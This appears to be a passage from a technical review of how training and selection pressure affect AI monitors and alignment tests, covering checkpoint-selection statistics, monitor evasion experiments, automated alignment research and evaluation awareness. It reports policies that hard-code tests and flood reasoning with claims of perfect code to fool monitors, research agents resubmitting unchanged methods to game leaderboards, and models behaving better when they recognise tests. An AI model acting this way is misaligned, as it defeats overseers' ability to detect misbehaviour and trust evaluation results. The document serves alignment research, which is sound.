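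The experiments support Yudkowsky's mechanism but not the claim that it always determines the outcome. OpenAI's coding model and many of the runs by Wong and colleagues moved towards misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Cundy and Gleave, like Taufeeque and colleagues, produced honest policies by using sensitive detectors and strong KL penalties, but with small models and on tasks where the researchers could check the truth. A frontier developer usually can't, so it would need some other measure, kept out of training, to know whether its model had become honest or had learned to evade the monitor.

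Developers have more reason to be cautious about rewards from monitors of written reasoning than about rewards from probes. People can read a chain of thought directly, but once a model stops stating its plans there, a new monitor of the same text can't find them. A developer can train a new probe on the changed activations, as Taufeeque and colleagues did. However, this requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour, which the developer won't have if every existing monitor missed it.

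## Evaluating checkpoints and keeping some measures out of training

Developers save checkpoints throughout a run and evaluate them. Their decisions based on the results affect which weights they end up with, even though the results don't enter the loss and so no gradient pushes the model towards better scores. If scores on a coding benchmark start to fall, developers may stop the run. If the latest checkpoint cheats on tasks that an earlier one did honestly, they may go back to the earlier one, repair the environment and continue from there. They may also add data for a skill that lags, or release whichever checkpoint scores highest.

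Choosing a checkpoint by its test score puts much weaker pressure on the model than using the score as a reward. A choice among 20 checkpoints can use at most about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) of information from the test, while a reinforcement learning run with 256 scored responses per step collects 128,000 scores in 500 steps. But repeated choices add up. If a developer tests two continuations at each of 12 points and keeps the better one, the final model is one of 4,096 that the run could have produced.

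### The best of 20 checkpoints

Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally good and would each get 80% of all possible questions right. The developer tests each on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} = 0.0179,$$

or about 1.8 points. The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the winner scores about 1.87 × 1.79 = 3.3 points too high. The developer would report 83.3% for a model that is no better than the other 19.

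The errors are independent only if each checkpoint gets different questions. Developers normally reuse the same 500, so an unusually hard set lowers every score. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of $r$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it to about 1.7 points.

Choosing the highest score still helps if the checkpoints really differ. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent, the winner scores about 3.8 points above the average checkpoint, but its true accuracy is only about 0.9 points higher. With 5,000 questions, it scores 2.1 points above average and its true accuracy is 1.6 points higher. This overestimate is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The remedy is to test the winner again on questions that played no part in the choice.

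A second test doesn't help with an error that both tests share. If a checkpoint scores well because it has learned to look honest, it will probably look honest on the new questions too.

### Discarding failures instead of training on them

When a test detects misalignment, a developer can train the model to pass it or discard the model and try something else. The researcher Matt MacDermott argues that the two approaches have very different results, even though both select for passing the test.

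In his example, a developer has a list of training ideas, and 10% of them produce aligned models. A test is correct 90% of the time, for aligned and misaligned models alike. It is also easy to circumvent, because for every misaligned model that fails, there is a very similar set of weights that passes and is just as misaligned.

Suppose the developer tries 1,000 ideas and uses the test only at the end of each run. Of the 100 aligned models, 90 pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds to the loss a penalty for failing the test, the easiest way to reduce a misaligned model's loss is a small change that lets it pass without making it aligned. Nearly all 1,000 models then pass, and only 10% of them are aligned. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the assumptions, the 10% is a judgement about what gradient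 descent would do, as MacDermott acknowledges.

He compares this to two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Both test for this by asking for a translation of one sentence. Alice stops people in the street and asks them, so the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the prize and the sentence, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation.

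Discarding models that fail a test helps much less if aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of ideas produce an aligned model and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. MacDermott notes that several independent tests could make up for not having a very good one. Five independent tests of this quality would raise the chance to 24%. But if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 45%, the developer would need about 41 training runs for each model that passed all five.

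The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. A commenter objected that alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. In the extreme version, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance of alignment. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is back at 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes should therefore trust that pass less the more failures came before it.

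MacDermott acknowledges that real developers don't draw ideas at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually look for the highest score instead of accepting any passing score. He argues that this is still much closer to random sampling than gradient descent is, and that overfitting to validation scores has been a much smaller problem in practice.

### When training on the test is better

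A published reply to MacDermott points out that the chance of ending up with an aligned model depends on two quantities, and that training on a test can change both:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

The first factor on the right measures how informative the test is, and the second is the odds that training produces an aligned model. In MacDermott's example they are 9 and 1/9. Training on the test may reduce the first factor from 9 to 1, which makes the test useless. But if it also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer ends up with a 60% chance of alignment, compared with 50% from discarding models that fail the test. In this example, training on the test is better whenever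 it raises the share above 50%.

It also takes fewer runs. Only 18% of models pass in MacDermott's example, so a developer would need an average of 5.6 runs to get one that passes. At the reply's hypothetical price of $10 billion per run, that would cost $56 billion. A test for deciding whether to start again is of little use to a developer who can afford only one run.

According to the reply, training on a test is most likely to help early on, when the model can't yet fake the result and its values can still change. The same test may be worthless at the end of training, when a capable model can pass it whatever its values are. The reply also proposes using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas produce aligned models, and dropping the ideas that don't. This makes better use of a failure than discarding one model and trying another idea from the same list.

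MacDermott's conclusion therefore depends on how easily the model can change its test result without changing its values. Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, suggests that this may not be so easy, because a model needs new abilities to become generally sneakier. New abilities usually take many training steps, whereas a few examples can be enough to reverse a tendency. If so, training against misbehaviour that developers have caught would usually remove it before the model learned to hide it.

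This hypothesis is untested. The proposed experiment would start with a model that misbehaves often in "deployment" and rarely in "testing", train it on good behaviour in the cases where testers caught it misbehaving, and measure whether it still misbehaves in deployment. Clymer doesn't think earlier work settles the question. In one well-known study, training against a model's hidden bad behaviour made it follow its secret trigger more reliably. But the trigger was as simple as a year in the prompt, so the model needed almost no new ability to recognise it. The experiments with monitors in the previous section produced both honest and evasive models, so the answer probably depends on the test and the task.

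### Do monitors outside the reward keep working?

MacDermott's argument requires a test that training does not affect, and keeping the test out of the reward may not ensure this. If a policy learns to write reassuring comments because they earn better scores from one monitor, the same comments may also fool a monitor that was not used in training. Researchers at Aether Research measured this effect in 2026.

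They trained Qwen3-8B in the coding environment from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where a policy can cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. Apart from a small penalty on length, the reward was

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,s,$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the code passes the visible test and 0 otherwise, $s$ is one monitor's suspicion score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is usually 1. Policies that stayed honest solved only about 60% of the problems, so cheating paid if the monitor missed it.

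Six monitors scored the policy's responses. Each run trained against one of them, except the control runs, which trained against none. Four of the monitors used language models. The weaker model was Claude Haiku 3, with an AUROC of 0.90, and the stronger was DeepSeek's chat model, with 0.99. Each had one version that read only the output and another that also read the reasoning. The other two monitors were probes, one trained on examples of this cheat. Both probes read a frozen copy of the starting model, so drift in the policy's own activations could not directly affect their scores.

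The Aether team separated two ways in which a monitor can fail. *Evasion* means that the average suspicion score of cheating responses falls, so that an alarm threshold set before training misses more of them. *Degradation* means that the monitor gets worse at telling cheating from honest work at any threshold. To measure degradation, the team used $d'$, the distance between the average scores in standard deviations:

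$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{cheat}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The second formula holds if both sets of scores are normally distributed and $\sigma$ is the root mean square of their standard deviations. The starting AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to a $d'$ of about 1.8 and 3.3. Like AUROC, $d'$ ignores a constant shift in the scores, so a policy can evade a monitor without degrading it.

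Policies that learned to evade one version of the weak monitor easily evaded the other. Policies trained against language-model monitors also got slightly lower suspicion scores from the probes. The reverse was less common, and the estimates are very uncertain. The strong monitor was very hard to evade, and policies trained against it started cheating only when the penalty was very low.

Most monitors got slightly worse even in the control runs, probably because the policy's responses changed as it cheated more. After the team subtracted this change, degradation looked like this:

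| Monitor in the reward | Effect on monitors outside the reward |
|---|---|
| Strong language model | Most became better at detecting cheating |
| Weak language model | The probes became worse |
| Probe | All the language models became clearly worse, perhaps more than the other probe did |

The last row is surprising, because one would expect a probe to share more weaknesses with another probe than with a language model that only reads text. The error bars are wide, and the team can't explain why some monitors degraded more when left out of the reward than when included in it. The team also says it couldn't have predicted whether training against one kind of monitor would help or harm the other.

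A monitor can give cheating higher suspicion scores and still get worse at separating it from honest work. In one run, the policy trained against the version of the weak monitor that also read the reasoning, and it learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This fooled the weak monitors. The strong monitor's suspicion scores rose, but the policy made the same claims about its honest solutions, so the scores for those rose too. For the strong monitor that also read the reasoning, $d'$ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of honest solutions would catch 98% of the cheating before training and 35% after. The weak monitors and the probes could no longer distinguish cheating from honest solutions at all.

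Across all runs, evasion seemed to transfer between monitors more than degradation did. If so, a developer can make many held-out monitors useful again by choosing a new threshold after training. But this requires labelled responses from the trained policy, as training a new probe does.

The strong monitor's robustness may also be less reassuring than it looks. On the rare occasions when a policy slightly lowered its suspicion score, the other monitors' scores tended to fall too, and the weak language model's fell by at least as much. A policy that could really fool the strong monitor might therefore fool all six, though this extrapolates from very small changes, often from 1.0 to 0.9.

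The team trained one model a few dozen times in one environment, so the individual numbers could easily be different with another model or environment. The experiment is still good evidence that a measure can deteriorate even when nobody trains on it. Because the deterioration was gradual, checking the held-out monitors several times during a run would catch it sooner than a single check at the end. But if the developer changes the run whenever a held-out monitor looks bad, the monitor is no longer held out.

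### Automated alignment researchers

A search over training methods applies the same kind of selection on a larger scale. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that search for ways to fix a model's misbehaviour. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received the scores and tried again. Most of the searches produced 150 to 220 methods.

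Three to five benchmarks determined the score for each problem. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores 0 overall. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for reward hacking.

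Chen and colleagues point out that these figures are somewhat too high, since each comes from the best of many noisy evaluations. On the 500-question test described earlier, the best of 150 equally good models would score about 4.7 points too high if the errors were independent. Running the same model five times and keeping the best result adds 1.16 standard errors to the score on average. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method.

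The researchers therefore hid one benchmark per problem completely from the agents and tested the methods on it. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. This is good evidence that the methods changed the model's behaviour and didn't just fit the visible benchmarks, though beating an untrained model is a weak test. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise.

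The researchers chose among the leading methods by their scores on the hidden benchmark. When they applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the gains on that benchmark remained. They also used Petri, an automated audit in which a language model converses with the target over several turns and tries to provoke misbehaviour. Models trained with the methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length. The audit is the more independent test because the researchers had not used it to make any choices, whereas they had used the hidden benchmark to help choose which methods to try on larger models.

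In a final experiment, the agent was weaker than the model it trained. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in safety scores, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

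That result is less reliable than the main ones because the agent optimised Petri scores directly and the comparison with the released model also used Petri. The researchers rejected solutions that made the model more likely to recognise a test or to refuse harmless requests, which removes two ways of gaming the audit but not others. They also didn't test whether any of the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier models normally go through.

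### Models that recognise a test

A test kept out of training can still mislead, because the model may recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave better than it would in real use. Choosing checkpoints by their test results can make the problem worse. Suppose that checkpoint A recognises 20% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, while checkpoint B recognises 50% and misbehaves in 12% of the rest. If neither misbehaves when it recognises a test, the measured rates are 8% for A and 6% for B. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lower rate would choose B, which behaves worse in deployment.

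In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers traced where such awareness arises by examining checkpoints of the reasoning model o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses whose reasoning mentioned that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training had included no alignment environments. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. The model also reasoned more about how its work would be graded or monitored, on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning can't explain this, because in at least one environment such thoughts became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

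Later alignment training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify a log, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where the model could deliberately answer questions badly to avoid an unwelcome consequence, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the first result reflects a model that learned to behave well for good reasons or one that stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

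Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises one. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of results when a model mentions testing in 20%. For example, in one set of tests for research sabotage, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when testers asked the two models to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 did slightly better.

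Researchers can get around this by changing the model's awareness directly. When Anthropic suppressed the internal features that Sonnet 4.5 used to represent a scenario as artificial, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The talk also reports that removing awareness led to more covert misbehaviour, while adding it led to less. So in at least some tests, awareness makes a model look safer than it is.

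How much safer is less clear. With the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so Transformer doesn't take the result as a sign of hidden misalignment. Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025) reports, however, that Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness accounted for part of the low rate of deception. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but considered the trend worth watching.

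### Do developers train towards their own tests?

Developers would partly cause evaluation awareness if they trained their models on situations that resemble their alignment tests. Redwood Research describes how this could happen with honeypots, scenarios in which a model seems to be unobserved and is tempted to misbehave. If a developer uses the same process to generate honeypots for training and testing, and real use looks different, the model may learn to recognise scenarios made by that process and behave well only in them.

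Critics have accused Anthropic of something like this. The researcher Alexa Pan argues that Sonnet 4.5 seems to behave better in alignment evaluations partly because it recognises them as tests. In another online discussion of the model, one participant had assumed that its pretraining data accidentally included similar tests, but came round to another's view that Anthropic had aimed its alignment training at the behaviours the tests measure. A further critic wanted outsiders to confirm that the company doesn't train against its alignment tests and has no tight feedback loop between its pre-release tests and its alignment training.

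The public evidence can't settle this. The o3 checkpoints show that awareness can rise tenfold without any alignment environments in training, so a model that recognises tests hasn't necessarily trained on anything like them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn also expects reinforcement learning to raise awareness by default, whoever does the training. In the experiment with the Opus 4.8 checkpoint, Anthropic's researchers optimised a model on an alignment audit and got a high score with little data. They present it as an early study, and it isn't evidence that the company trained the released model this way. But if the company did so in future, a good Petri score would become weak evidence of alignment.

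The line between using a test and training towards it is also unclear. Developers who catch a model misbehaving in deployment may turn the case into a test and then work to improve the score. This is a sensible way to fix a fault, but OpenAI warns that if a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is watching, this cycle could keep favouring models that correctly recognise when they are unobserved.

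### Letting outsiders examine a training run

Apollo Research proposes that third parties examine all of a model's later training, not just the final version. Its main concern is scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. A model that has just begun to scheme will probably reason about it in writing and make mistakes. Further training may teach it to be more careful about when it misbehaves, and pressure to keep reasoning short may remove the written evidence. Testing intermediate checkpoints could therefore reveal scheming that tests of the final model would miss.

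The proposal describes three kinds of assessment, which require increasingly sensitive or unusual access:

- In a *checkpoint evaluation*, outsiders test intermediate checkpoints. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for them and return the transcripts, or give them direct access so that they can follow up on what they find.
- In a *data inspection*, they look at the training examples, environments, reward models and the policy's responses during training. This can show whether the model earned reward for deceptive behaviour in training, which a test of a checkpoint can't establish.
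- In a *process review*, the developer gives them a record of what it noticed during the run and how it responded, including each time it went back to an earlier checkpoint or added data.

The process review addresses selection that no single test can reveal. Suppose a developer finds alarming thoughts in a model's reasoning, adds examples with more pleasant reasoning, and repeats this until the alarming thoughts disappear. Although the reward never included the reasoning and each correction may have been reasonable, after enough rounds the effect would be hard to distinguish from training directly against the chain of thought. Apollo Research calls this *meta-optimization*.

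Such assessments may not find what they are meant to find. The proposal's author sees a somewhat more than 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect at the end, and describes himself as very uncertain. If a property is easy to test in the final model, how the model acquired it doesn't matter much for safety. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it intends to carry out these assessments itself.

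The most obvious practical obstacle is giving evaluators access to training runs. Large collections of reasoning or training data are valuable to competitors, but outsiders can study them on the developer's machines, with limits on how much they can copy. Algorithmic details are harder to protect, because a person who has learned one can't forget it. Developers also have little reason to grant access until evaluators have a proven method, which evaluators can't develop without access. Apollo suggests starting with old runs, or with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, so that the developer has to share only the data used between them. The work can go on alongside training, so it wouldn't have to delay a release.

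Process reviews would expose much less of this material, and developers could probably agree on a common format for the record. But they have no standard for judging it, because nobody yet knows how many such corrections can be made during a run before its tests stop being informative.
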